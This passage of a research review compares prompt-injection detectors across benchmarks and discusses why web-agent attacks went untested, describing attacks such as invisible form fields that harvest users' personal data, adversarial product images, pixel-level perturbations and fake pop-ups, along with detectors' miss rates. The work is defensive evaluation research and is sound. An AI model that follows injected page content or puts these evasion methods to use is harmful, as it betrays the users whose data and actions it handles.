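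InjecGuard comes close to GPT-4o with a far smaller model, but NotInject probably favours it, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both InjecGuard's corrective training texts and the test sentences using the same prompt. InjecGuard also flagged one in seven of the ordinary harmless texts, far too many for a web agent that stops at every flag. Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may not represent the variety of real harmless inputs and may underestimate over-defense in fields such as healthcare and finance.

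Jacob and colleagues set such a low limit on false positives in *PromptShield* because attacks are rare. In their test, Prompt Guard at its default threshold caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. Suppose it checked 100,000 inputs, 100 of which contained an injection. At those rates, it would catch about 23 of the attacks and raise about 2,900 false alarms. Anyone reviewing the flags would soon stop taking them seriously.

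Their benchmark has about 24,000 test inputs. The harmless inputs include both chatbot conversations and requests from applications, while the attacks appear only in requests from applications. The training and test sets come from different datasets and use different phrases to introduce the injections, so a detector can't succeed on the test set just by memorising the phrases in the training set.

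When Prompt Guard's threshold was raised until it flagged about 1% of harmless inputs, the share of attacks it caught fell to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% at the same false-positive rate on its own data. Jacob and colleagues' detector caught 94.8% at that rate, but its training data resembled the test data much more closely than Prompt Guard's did. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test data, which a developer couldn't do in practice, and they say they should have used separate data.

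Among the older detectors, Prompt Guard had the highest AUROC, 0.874, compared with 0.765 for InjecGuard. But at a 1% false positive rate, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of the attacks, far more than Prompt Guard did.

Prompt Guard's false-positive rate is far lower here than in the other tests, probably partly because Jacob and colleagues followed its developers' advice and counted only its "jailbreak" label as a detection. The DataSentinel study also counted its "injection" label.

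### The 2025 critique

In May 2025, Jia, Shao and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that researchers had been overestimating defences of all kinds. They want every defence tested for utility and effectiveness. Utility is how well the system works when nobody is attacking it, so a detector needs a low false-positive rate. Effectiveness is how well the defence stops attacks, and they want it measured with many different texts and injected tasks, and with attacks designed against the particular defence.

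Some of their evidence concerns StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training a model to ignore injections. The methods' developers had tested them mainly with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. With more varied injections, an optimised attack scored 0.80 against StruQ on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the 0.04 the developers had reported. The trained models also became worse at ordinary tasks. On Open-Prompt-Injection without attacks, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

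For detectors, Jia and colleagues used Open-Prompt-Injection and a new set based on multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU-PI, with 200 clean and 1,000 attacked texts.

| Detector | Test set | FPR | FNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Open-Prompt-Injection | 89% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Prompt Guard | MMLU-PI | 84% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Attention Tracker | Open-Prompt-Injection | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
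| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 0% | 69% | 1.00 |

Attention Tracker ranked the MMLU-PI texts correctly (its AUROC was 1.00), but its threshold was wrong for exam questions. A developer with some labelled examples could fix this by moving the threshold, so the 69% miss rate is less serious than it looks. A web agent's developer would need labelled examples from web pages, though, and one threshold might not suit very different sites. Attacks designed against Attention Tracker are a bigger problem, because it missed at least 66% of them on both test sets.

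The critique is convincing about metrics and varied attacks, but it has gaps. Five of its six authors had worked on DataSentinel, which these tests left out. The new test set consists of short texts, like the older ones.

### What the tests left out

In the table, "long inputs" means texts approaching the length of a web page's HTML, and "low-FPR results" means detection rates at a fixed FPR of 1% or less.

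| Test | Whole web pages | Images | Long inputs | Matched harmless inputs | Low-FPR results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | No | No | No | Yes | Only for perplexity detectors |
| BIPIA | No | No | No | Yes, but not to count false alarms | No |
| AgentDojo | No | No | Some long tool outputs | Yes, the same tasks without attacks | No |
| NotInject | No | No | No | No | No |
| PromptShield | No | No | No | Partly, from the same datasets | Yes, down to 0.05% |
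| DataSentinel's evaluation | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Jia and colleagues' critique | No | No | No | Yes | No |

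## Do good scores carry over to new inputs?

Good scores often don't carry over to new inputs. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers re-tested detectors on inputs unlike their training data. Many detectors with good earlier scores missed most of the attacks or flagged a large share of the harmless texts. None of these re-tests used web pages as an agent sees them, but some came closer than the early tests by using the outputs of an agent's tools or documents as long as a page's HTML.

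### Holding out a whole dataset

Researchers usually train a classifier on most of their labelled texts and test it on the rest, so the test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much testing on the same datasets inflates the scores. The study combines 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, including injections, jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, much as TaskTracker does.

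With the usual split, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead left each dataset in turn out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.165.

The effect on a single dataset could be much larger. The classifier flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test when its training data included other emails from that corpus, and 17.4% when it didn't. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool responses, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% and the one built on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

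Fomin's explanation is that the classifiers partly learn to recognise datasets. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognising one of these is enough to predict the label. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but it is unproven because removing the features Fomin had identified as shortcuts hardly changed the results. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

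### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Fomin mostly tested classifiers trained for the study. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu tested fifteen released detectors on the kind of text they would check inside an agent. The texts come from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task.

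Liu first runs these calls with no attack and no language model, and records what the tools return. This "clean replay" produced AgentDojo's 339 outputs and another 1,533 from τ-bench. Nobody has to label the outputs, because no attacks were added to the data.

To produce the attacked outputs, Liu plants an attack where an outsider could write, repeats the same calls, and labels an output as injected if it differs from its clean version. This "differential replay" replaced a simpler method, which searched each output for the attack text. AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long texts, so the search labelled every output containing one particular attack as harmless. A detector that caught that attack would have appeared to raise false alarms.

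τ-bench has no place for an attacker to write, so Liu added InjecAgent's attacks to product names, which a seller on a marketplace could choose.

The next table shows false alarms at each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs. The last four detectors date from 2026, and Sheltron, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs were built for agents.

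| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's second model | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
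| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The flagged outputs contain no instructions. PIGuard gives its highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's confirmation that it has updated a password. An agent that stops at every flag would fail that password-update task every time. If PIGuard's errors were spread evenly, they would block about 70% of AgentDojo's tasks. The actual figure is lower because the errors cluster in certain tasks, but that doesn't help users who need those tasks.

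Liu compares rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two benchmarks put a pair of detectors in the same order. It is 1 if all pairs agree, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. For false-positive rates on the two agent benchmarks, the correlation is 0.67, so about five pairs in six agree. The rates themselves carry over less well. Prismor flags 6.5% of the harmless outputs in one benchmark and 46.2% in the other.

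Detection carries over much worse. The following table gives each detector's TPR at 1% FPR, with the threshold set separately for each benchmark.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's second model | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
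| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, so a detector's rank on one doesn't help predict its rank on the other. Between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation is 0.28. With only fifteen detectors, a moderate relationship could still exist, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a detector. According to Liu, the company Mozilla.ai concluded in 2025 from BIPIA's emails and tables that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively, but PIGuard is one of the worst options for an agent like AgentDojo's.

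The detection rates in the AgentDojo column are less precise than they look, because a single odd harmless output can change them a great deal. The 585 harmless outputs appear to be the same 195 counted once for each of three attacks, so the 1% limit allows a false alarm on only one of them. This imprecision can't explain PIGuard's low detection rate, which has a 95% interval of 0% to 4.4%. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73% of the AgentDojo attacks, but it also flags 20% of the harmless outputs, some of which score as high as the attacks.

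### What the detectors had learned from

PIGuard's training data explains its 95.1%. The published data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. When Liu tested PIGuard only on attacks from the other half, none of which appear in its training data, its detection rate fell by less than three points. PIGuard had therefore learned what BIPIA's emails and tables look like with an attack inside, rather than just memorising the attacks, and the test used more emails and tables of the same kind.

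A second comparison tests whether training on an attack's text helps a detector catch it in a new setting. PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on the attack text therefore didn't improve detection in this test, although a few easy instructions among the nine could have raised the second figure.

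Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. Horizon-Labs fits this conclusion well. It was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it ranks first on both agent benchmarks, although Liu's search found no attack text from any of the benchmarks in its training data.

Other detectors fit this pattern less well. Sheltron was also trained on agent inputs but catches only a fifth of the AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet it catches more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough of their training data to check for benchmark examples, and the search can detect only exact copies. The form of the training data probably matters a lot, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of a detector's age, base model or context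 length.

Liu also tested two language models as judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and showed them the user's request along with the tool output. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, but at most 15% on BIPIA. One reason may be that the judges were asked about actions the user didn't request, while many BIPIA attacks only change the answer. In Fomin's tests, the same Llama model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the prompt. With the prompt that led it to catch 93%, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. Results for small judges like these are weak evidence about how stronger ones would perform.

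### Harmless text about security

Shire and Kim looked more closely at false alarms in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts and tested them on ordinary held-out prompts and several harder sets. Their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder, reached an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

They then gave it 872 harmless prompts from three public collections of conversations and instructions, chosen because they mention subjects such as security or system prompts. It flagged 31.4% of them. It also flagged 48.1% of 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks.

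Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because about a third of all these harmless prompts score above 0.9. With the best threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the detector still flagged an average of 22.6% of the harmless prompts from public collections across five training runs.

Shire and Kim next added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts but barely changed on the prompts from public collections, going from 31.4% to 31.0%. With a second encoder, DistilBERT, false alarms also fell much more on the first set (48.4% to 1.2%) than on the second (46.1% to 39.0%). Increasing the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference.

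The added examples resembled the specially written test prompts, so the detectors probably learned to recognise that style of harmless text. This adds to the doubts about InjecGuard's good result on NotInject. Shire and Kim didn't try adding examples from public collections, which might work better.

The one-in-three figure applies only to this detector and these topics, and does not estimate false alarms in ordinary use. On the same 872 prompts, Protect AI's second model flagged 8.3% and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2%. Both rates are lower, but Prompt Guard 2 also caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test, while Protect AI's model caught 86%.

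### Unfamiliar attacks

Wang and colleagues built PromptSleuth-Bench to test defences against attacks of increasing difficulty. The easy level uses known techniques, the medium level adds new ones such as emotional pressure, and the hard level mixes several tasks in one input. DataSentinel made no errors at the easy level. At the medium level it flagged 40% of the harmless inputs and missed 55% of the attacks, and at the hard level it flagged every harmless input but missed 28% of the attacks. PromptArmor's performance declined less, but its miss rate rose from 4% at the easy level to 12% at the medium level and 35% at the hard level.

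Wang and colleagues also report an overall miss rate of 67% for DataSentinel on the benchmark. That is higher than its miss rate at any of the three levels, which is impossible if both sets of results cover the same inputs. The other studies make the decline from easy to hard believable, but its size is uncertain.

A small experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Prompt Guard 2 missed 59% of the attacks in an existing dataset. After the researchers fine-tuned it on that dataset, it classified every example in the dataset correctly. They then changed the content of the attacks but kept their structure, and the fine-tuned model missed 85 out of 100, so its perfect score did not carry over. They didn't run the original model on the changed attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped with those.

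### Long documents

Most of the texts so far are short, but *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Its four tasks are reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing code and summarising an email thread. Each task has a set of 100 documents generated with GPT-5 and a set of real ones. In the detector tests, the injected text is written as if someone in authority, such as the conference organisers, were demanding a particular result.

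The table gives the range over the four jobs for the generated documents.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding classifier | 0% | 100% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |

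Three of these detectors are useless here because they give every document the same label. DataSentinel flagged one of 700 short harmless texts, but it flags more than half of the long ones. A very long document may make its detection model fail to output the secret key even without an attack. PIShield raises no false alarms, perhaps because its training data included long texts, but it misses many attacks. Results on the real documents are similar.

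The false alarms are good evidence of a problem with such documents, since they don't depend on the attack. The missed attacks are harder to interpret, because the text is longer than in the older tests and the attack is also different. Liu and colleagues changed only the length in one experiment, from a paper's abstract to the whole paper, but they tested other defences rather than detectors. Attacks on a model trained to resist injections succeeded 0% of the time with the abstract and 78% with the full paper.

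They also ran the detectors on each document segment by segment. Smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and no detector did well on both at any segment size.

### Why does Prompt Guard 2 look so different?

In Liu's study, Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of harmless tool outputs and 0.3% of ordinary passages. In LongPIBench, it flagged 41% to 95% of the generated documents and 46% to 100% of the real ones.

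Length explains some of this. A 20,000-token document splits into about 40 segments of 512 tokens, and Prompt Guard 2 can raise a false alarm on any of them. But if it wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless segments, and the errors are independent, it would flag only 11% of harmless documents this long. To reach the 75% that LongPIBench reports for generated papers, the rate per segment would have to be about 3.4%, more than ten times as high.

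Subject matter doesn't explain these false alarms well either. Prompt Guard 2 flags harmless text more often when it is about security, including 15% of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts in PIDS-Bench, but few résumés or old business emails discuss security. LongPIBench's real email threads come from the Enron corpus, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged all the harmless ones. Fomin ran it on 10,000 Enron emails and about 31,000 other harmless texts, and it flagged 0.4% of the total. Even if all of those false alarms were Enron emails, the rate for the emails would be below 2%.

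The remaining possible explanation is how the detector was run. Liu used a threshold of 0.5 and segments of 512 tokens, as Meta's documentation recommends. The LongPIBench paper gives neither setting for its main results. It reports many false alarms and almost no missed attacks, which a very low threshold or very small segments would produce.

LongPIBench may also have swapped the two versions of Prompt Guard. In several earlier tests, the first version flagged most harmless texts and missed few attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged little and missed many in other tests. LongPIBench reports the reverse. But the first version's low flagging rate there could instead come from counting only its "jailbreak" label, as Jacob and colleagues did. Until someone reruns the test with known settings, the LongPIBench figures are weak evidence that Prompt Guard 2 itself over-flags long documents.

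### How much of this applies to web pages?

A detector's score on inputs from the same source as its training data poorly predicts its performance on inputs from other sources. This held for several kinds of detector and text, and there is no reason to expect web pages to be an exception. Scores on a benchmark of web pages could mislead in the same way if developers trained the detector on pages from that benchmark.

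Some evidence also suggests that page structure will cause false alarms. Liu's tests included GitHub README files, which are full of HTML tables, badges and links. Removing the markup lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate on these files from 24.6% to 5.6%. In Shire and Kim's tests, the DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious when they were wrapped in JSON, a common data format, compared with 38% of the set they came from. A detector may therefore flag a page's raw HTML more often than a plain-text version of the same page. This is an extrapolation, since a README is much simpler than a shop's page and neither study compared different views of the same web page.

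A detector can have a low false-positive rate on text from the web and still raise many false alarms on the text an agent reads. Protect AI's second model flagged only 0.5% of the web passages in Liu's study, but these were 80 to 220 words long, came from educational sites and had no menus, forms or reviews. The same model flagged 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs.

The share of tasks blocked in these benchmarks can't be used as an estimate for web agents. A web agent may read many more pages per task than the few outputs an agent reads in these benchmarks, which would give a detector more chances to stop it. But consecutive observations of one site look alike, so the errors would probably cluster even more than they did in AgentDojo.

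The rankings are even weaker evidence. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, so it is a sensible detector to try, but Sheltron and Prismor nearly swapped places between two benchmarks that both consist of tool outputs. Web pages differ more from those benchmarks than the benchmarks differ from each other. LongPIBench suggests that length will be a problem, but its papers and emails have little in common with a page's HTML besides length.

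All of these tests used text, so they provide no evidence about screenshots. Their attacks also contain instructions about what the model should do or what answer it should give. A misleading form field, like the address field on the kettle shop's page, contains neither kind of instruction, so a detector could do well in all of these tests and still be unable to recognise it.

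## Why were web agents left out of the tests?

The first version of *WAInjectBench* (Liu et al., October 2025) says that researchers had developed many detectors for general prompt injection but had not systematically evaluated any for web agents. It hardly explains why. Researchers had already published six sets of attacks on web agents between June 2024 and June 2025, so a shortage of attacks wasn't the reason. The papers behind those sets contain some clues, but none discusses the question directly, so much of the explanation is inference.

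### Six sets of attacks

In VWA-Adv and WASP, the attacker is an ordinary user of a site who can change only their own content. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced VWA-Adv, whose 200 tasks take place on the mock shopping, classifieds and forum sites of *VisualWebArena* (2024), a test environment for agents that process images. For example, someone selling an expensive kettle might upload a product photo with changes too small for a person to notice. The photo fills less than 5% of the screenshot. Some agents use a captioning model to describe images, and the altered photo makes that model write a caption that serves the attacker. These attacks succeeded in 67% of tasks against an agent using GPT-4V and 31% against one using GPT-4o. When the attacker instead added text to the listing, the attack worked on GPT-4o 40% of the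 time.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) used simple hand-written injections posted on copies of the forum site Reddit and the software development site GitLab. The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues quote a success rate of up to 97.6% for the same benchmark and don't explain the difference.

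*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 attacked pages that imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger. A person could easily read the injections, which appear in pop-ups, emails and chat messages, but the user has left the agent to work alone. Some of the agents work only in a browser, while others can also open files and run commands on the user's computer. Liu and colleagues describe the attacker as a user of the site in one place and as its owner in another. "User" is closer to *VPI-Bench*, which assumes that the attacker controls something like a shop page or an email and hasn't broken into the platform.

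In *EIA* and *WebInject*, the attacker controls the whole page. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) adds form fields, usually invisible, to saved copies of real web pages. If the agent types the user's personal data into such a field, the attacker receives it. The attacker may be a dishonest site developer or someone who has tampered with a software library the site uses. The best variant of the attack worked in 70% of the 177 tested steps in which an agent had to enter personal data.

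*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), later published as *WebInject* (2025), describes an attack that slightly changes the colours of a page's pixels without adding any text. The attacker uses full access to the agent's model to calculate the changes, so the results apply to open models. Against five of these, the attack made the agent carry out an action the attacker had chosen, such as a click at a particular point, 96% to 98% of the time on average.

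The Pop-up attack is harder to classify. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) drew fake pop-ups directly onto the agents' screenshots, and some of their tasks used a desktop computer rather than the web. They suggest that a real attacker could buy advertising space or email the image. Liu and colleagues recreated the pop-ups by editing the page's source code, so they treat the attacker as the site's owner.

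The table follows Liu and colleagues' list of the observations that each attack changes.

| Attack set | First posted | Attacker | What the attacker changes | Affected observations | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv | June 2024 | Ordinary user | One product image | Screenshot, images and captions | Up to 67% |
| EIA | September 2024 | Site owner | Form fields and their labels | HTML, accessibility tree, sometimes screenshot | Up to 70% |
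| Pop-up | November 2024 | Site owner or advertiser | Pop-ups | Screenshot, accessibility tree, list of numbered elements | 86% on average |
| WASP | April 2025 | Ordinary user | Posts and issue reports | Screenshot and all text views | Up to 86%, partial success |
| WebInject | May 2025 | Site owner with access to the model | Pixel colours | Screenshot, HTML | 96–98% on average |
| VPI-Bench | June 2025 | Ordinary user | Pop-ups, emails and messages | Screenshot and all text views | Up to 100% for browser agents, 51% for computer-use agents |

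These success rates aren't comparable. Pop-up measures the share of steps at which the agent clicked a pop-up, while VWA-Adv measures success by the state of the site at the end of the task. The tests also favour the attacker to different degrees. The 86% in Pop-up is for an attacker who knows what the user asked for. When the attacker had to guess this from the screen, the rate for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena fell from 62% to 8%.

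### Did the attacks come too late?

The next table sets the work on detectors beside the work on web agents.

| Year | Detectors and their tests | Web-agent environments and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open-Prompt-Injection, BIPIA, JailGuard | WebArena |
| 2024 | AgentDojo, NotInject, embedding classifiers, Attention Tracker | VisualWebArena (January), VWA-Adv (June), EIA (September), Pop-up (November) |
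| 2025 | PromptShield, DataSentinel, Jia and colleagues' critique (May), PromptArmor (July) | WASP (April), WebInject (May), VPI-Bench (June) |

Open-Prompt-Injection and BIPIA couldn't have used any of the six sets, because none existed in 2023. Later papers kept reusing those early tests. DataSentinel, for example, reused the seven short language tasks from Open-Prompt-Injection in 2025. Reusing a test set makes new results comparable with old ones, which is probably why the inputs stayed short after longer ones became available.

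Timing can't explain the whole gap, though. Three of the attack sets were public by the end of 2024, before PromptShield and DataSentinel, and all six were public when PromptArmor appeared in July 2025.

Research on detectors overlapped with research on attacks against web agents. Neil Gong of Duke University co-wrote the papers on Open-Prompt-Injection, DataSentinel and WebInject, yet the first version of the WebInject paper tests no detectors. In his group, at least, the people working on detectors must have known about attacks on web agents, so a lack of awareness can't explain the missing tests.

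Low demand may have mattered more. Liao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that web agents were not yet ready for real-life use. Companies were already running chatbots and other applications that read outside text, so developers had reason to test their detectors on those first.

### What the attack papers tested

Several of the attack papers did test defences, and some of these came close to being detectors. Liao and colleagues ran their attacked pages through VirusTotal, a service that scans for malware, and it flagged none of them. VirusTotal looks for malicious code, whereas their attack, EIA, adds ordinary sentences to a page, so VirusTotal's failure is not evidence about detectors built to read such sentences. Liao and colleagues also tried three prompts that warned the agent about injections, but these had almost no effect on the attack's success.

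Wu and colleagues told the agent to stop as soon as it noticed a malicious instruction or a mismatch between a caption and the screenshot. This instruction in effect made the agent its own detector, but didn't make the attacks less successful. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text only lowered their success rate from 31% to 27.5%.

A third defence worked much better. Wu and colleagues gave each image to a model separately, asked for a new caption, and replaced the original caption if the two disagreed. This reduced the success rate of the original attack almost to zero. But an attacker can also target the model that writes the new captions, and they estimate that up to 38% of such attacks could succeed. The check also requires many model calls, because 70% of the pages in their tests had more than ten images. They report its effect as an attack success rate, which doesn't give the check's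 TPR or FPR.

Zhang and colleagues found that neither defensive prompts nor a notice labelling the pop-up as an advertisement was an effective defence. They suggest adding a module that detects malicious instructions in the agent's observations, but didn't test one. Cao and colleagues also recommend a guard model without testing one, although several of them later helped build WebAgentGuard.

Cao and colleagues did test Anthropic's computer-use agent, which combined a model trained to resist injections with a proprietary layer of defences. That layer may have included a detector, but the test can't isolate its effect. They credit the built-in defences with some protection because attacks succeeded less often against this agent than against browser agents without such a layer. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they ran in both kinds of agent, are less clear.

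| Imitated site | ASR, computer-use agent with Anthropic's defences | ASR, browser agent without them |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32% | 100% |
| Booking.com | 37% | 98% |
| BBC News | 17% | 97% |
| Messenger | 46% | 17% |
| Email | 37% | 37% |

The protected agent did much better on the three sites with pop-ups, no better on email and worse on Messenger. The two agents also had different sets of malicious tasks, so the defences may not have caused the differences.

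"Never systematically tested" therefore has a fairly narrow meaning. None of the papers on VWA-Adv, EIA, Pop-up, VPI-Bench or WebInject (first version of the paper) reports both the attacks a prompt injection detector caught on web pages and the harmless pages it flagged. Companies may have run such tests privately for their own products.

### Benchmarks for agents, not detectors

Web agents were most likely left out because preparing the test data would take extra work. The six sets measure whether an agent does what the attacker wants, but testing a detector requires labelled inputs. A VPI-Bench test case, for instance, contains a web address, commands that set up the computer, the user's request and the attacker's aim, but no label for the text or screenshot that contains the injection. Testing a detector would therefore mean opening the page, recording what the agent receives and adding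 the labels.

Liu and colleagues later did this work for all six sets. They rendered the attacked pages and took screenshots, but this failed for 15 of the VWA-Adv images. For EIA, they inserted each of 62 instructions at eight places on a page, producing 496 screenshots. None of this is especially difficult, but testing a detector on BIPIA or Open-Prompt-Injection takes far less effort. *PIArena* makes a similar point about the complicated setups of agent benchmarks.

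An agent's behaviour can't replace the missing labels. An agent may fail to carry out an attack because it isn't capable enough, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". Cao and colleagues found that UI-TARS, an agent model that works from screenshots, was misled by their injections but couldn't complete the malicious tasks. A detector should still flag the page, because it contains an injection whether or not the agent completes the attack.

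Some of the sets also lack harmless examples. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen and colleagues could report only recall on VPI-Bench and EIA, because all the samples they obtained from those sets contained attacks. They recreated the Pop-up attack on popular websites and collected both attacked and harmless pages so that they could also count false alarms.

The missing benign examples only partly explain why nobody measured an FPR. Nobody could calculate one directly from the published samples, but with some extra work the original pages could have served as matched controls, because EIA's pages come from saved copies of real sites and VWA-Adv uses the existing pages of VisualWebArena.

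### How web pages differ from the earlier test inputs

Earlier tests usually gave a detector one short text, such as an email or a message for a spam filter. A shop's page combines menus, prices, forms, advertisements and reviews from different people. Wu and colleagues divide a site into a trusted part, such as the platform's own design, and an untrusted part, such as a seller's listing. A detector that receives the whole page as a single string doesn't have this division, so it may apply the same standard to the shop's own buttons and a stranger's review.

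Someone therefore has to decide which pieces of the page to check. Liu and colleagues had people select comments and issue reports from 120 pages, leaving out the menus and buttons around them. This gave 806 text segments, or almost seven per page. Splitting a page this way also avoids the 512-token limit of the smaller detectors, so page length alone can't have prevented a test.

Pages also contain text that visitors never see. Developers attach descriptions to buttons and form fields for screen reader users, and they hide some elements until an animation reveals them. Liao and colleagues considered removing all invisible elements as a defence against EIA, but concluded that this could break legitimate pages. An email reduced to plain text doesn't pose this problem.

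Screenshots were a bigger obstacle. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes agents that work from screenshots alone, without the HTML. A text detector can't check what such an agent sees unless other software first reads the words in the image, and even then the detector would miss WebInject's changes to the pixels. Some guard models accepted images, but Cao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both say that earlier guard models mainly targeted jailbreaks. Someone using a jailbreak might want instructions for making a bomb, whereas an attacker who plants an injection on a web page might want the agent to upload a file, which users also ask agents to do.

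### Pages full of legitimate instructions

Agents need many of the instructions on a web page. Liao and colleagues mention text that explains what a page element is for and labels that describe how a form works. They argue that an agent trained to ignore every instruction in its data would find it harder to use the web. Zhang and colleagues tested a defensive prompt that told the agent to ignore any on-screen instruction to click something. The prompt reduced the attack's success by about a quarter, but they warn that it might also make an agent ignore useful directions.

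The risk of flagging such text was a good reason to measure detectors' false alarms on web pages, and it seems unlikely to have stopped anyone from testing them. But it may have made detectors look unpromising to the people who designed the attacks. Liao and colleagues dismissed a filter for suspicious keywords without testing it, because their injected sentences looked like ordinary guidance.

### Attacks without instructions

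Some of the attacks also fall outside what most detectors treat as an injection. Liu and colleagues had two people check each of the 991 attacked text segments in their collection, and 390 contained no explicit instruction. Of these, 204 were image captions from VWA-Adv, such as one that gives a false price, and 186 were misleading form labels from EIA. A developer whose detector looks for commands could reasonably regard a false price as fraud that other software should handle.

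Differences in terminology may have reinforced this division. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks in terms of "adversarial robustness", a term from research on images that fool classifiers, while Liao and colleagues use "environmental injection". A developer searching for prompt injection data might have missed both papers, although Liao and colleagues describe EIA as a form of indirect prompt injection.

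But the other 601 segments contain explicit instructions, including every segment from WASP, Pop-up and VPI-Bench. The WASP attacks would have been particularly easy to use in tests of the detectors available at the time, since they are short texts that strangers post on a site.

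## What did the first web-agent benchmark find?

The best general-purpose detectors caught most attacks that gave the agent a readable command, with one large exception, but almost none of the others. This is the main result of *WAInjectBench*, which Liu and colleagues posted in October 2025 and revised for a workshop in November 2026. In the revision, the best text detector caught 28% of the attacked text segments and the best image detector caught 38% of the attacked images, both with very few false alarms. These averages are hard to interpret because the best text detector caught between 0% and 96% of segments depending on the attack, and the benchmark has far more examples of some attacks than of others.

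### The attacked and harmless examples

A text segment in the benchmark is one meaningful piece of a page, such as a comment, an email, an image caption or a form label. The attacked segments and images come from the six attack sets described in the previous section.

| Attack set | Text segments | Of these, with an explicit instruction | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv | 298 | 94 | 298 product images, 283 screenshots |
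| EIA | 248 | 62 | 496 screenshots |
| Pop-up | 216 | 216 | 216 screenshots |
| WASP | 84 | 84 | 84 screenshots |
| VPI-Bench | 145 | 145 | 145 screenshots |
| WebInject | 0 | 0 | 500 screenshots |
| Total | 991 | 601 | 2,022 |

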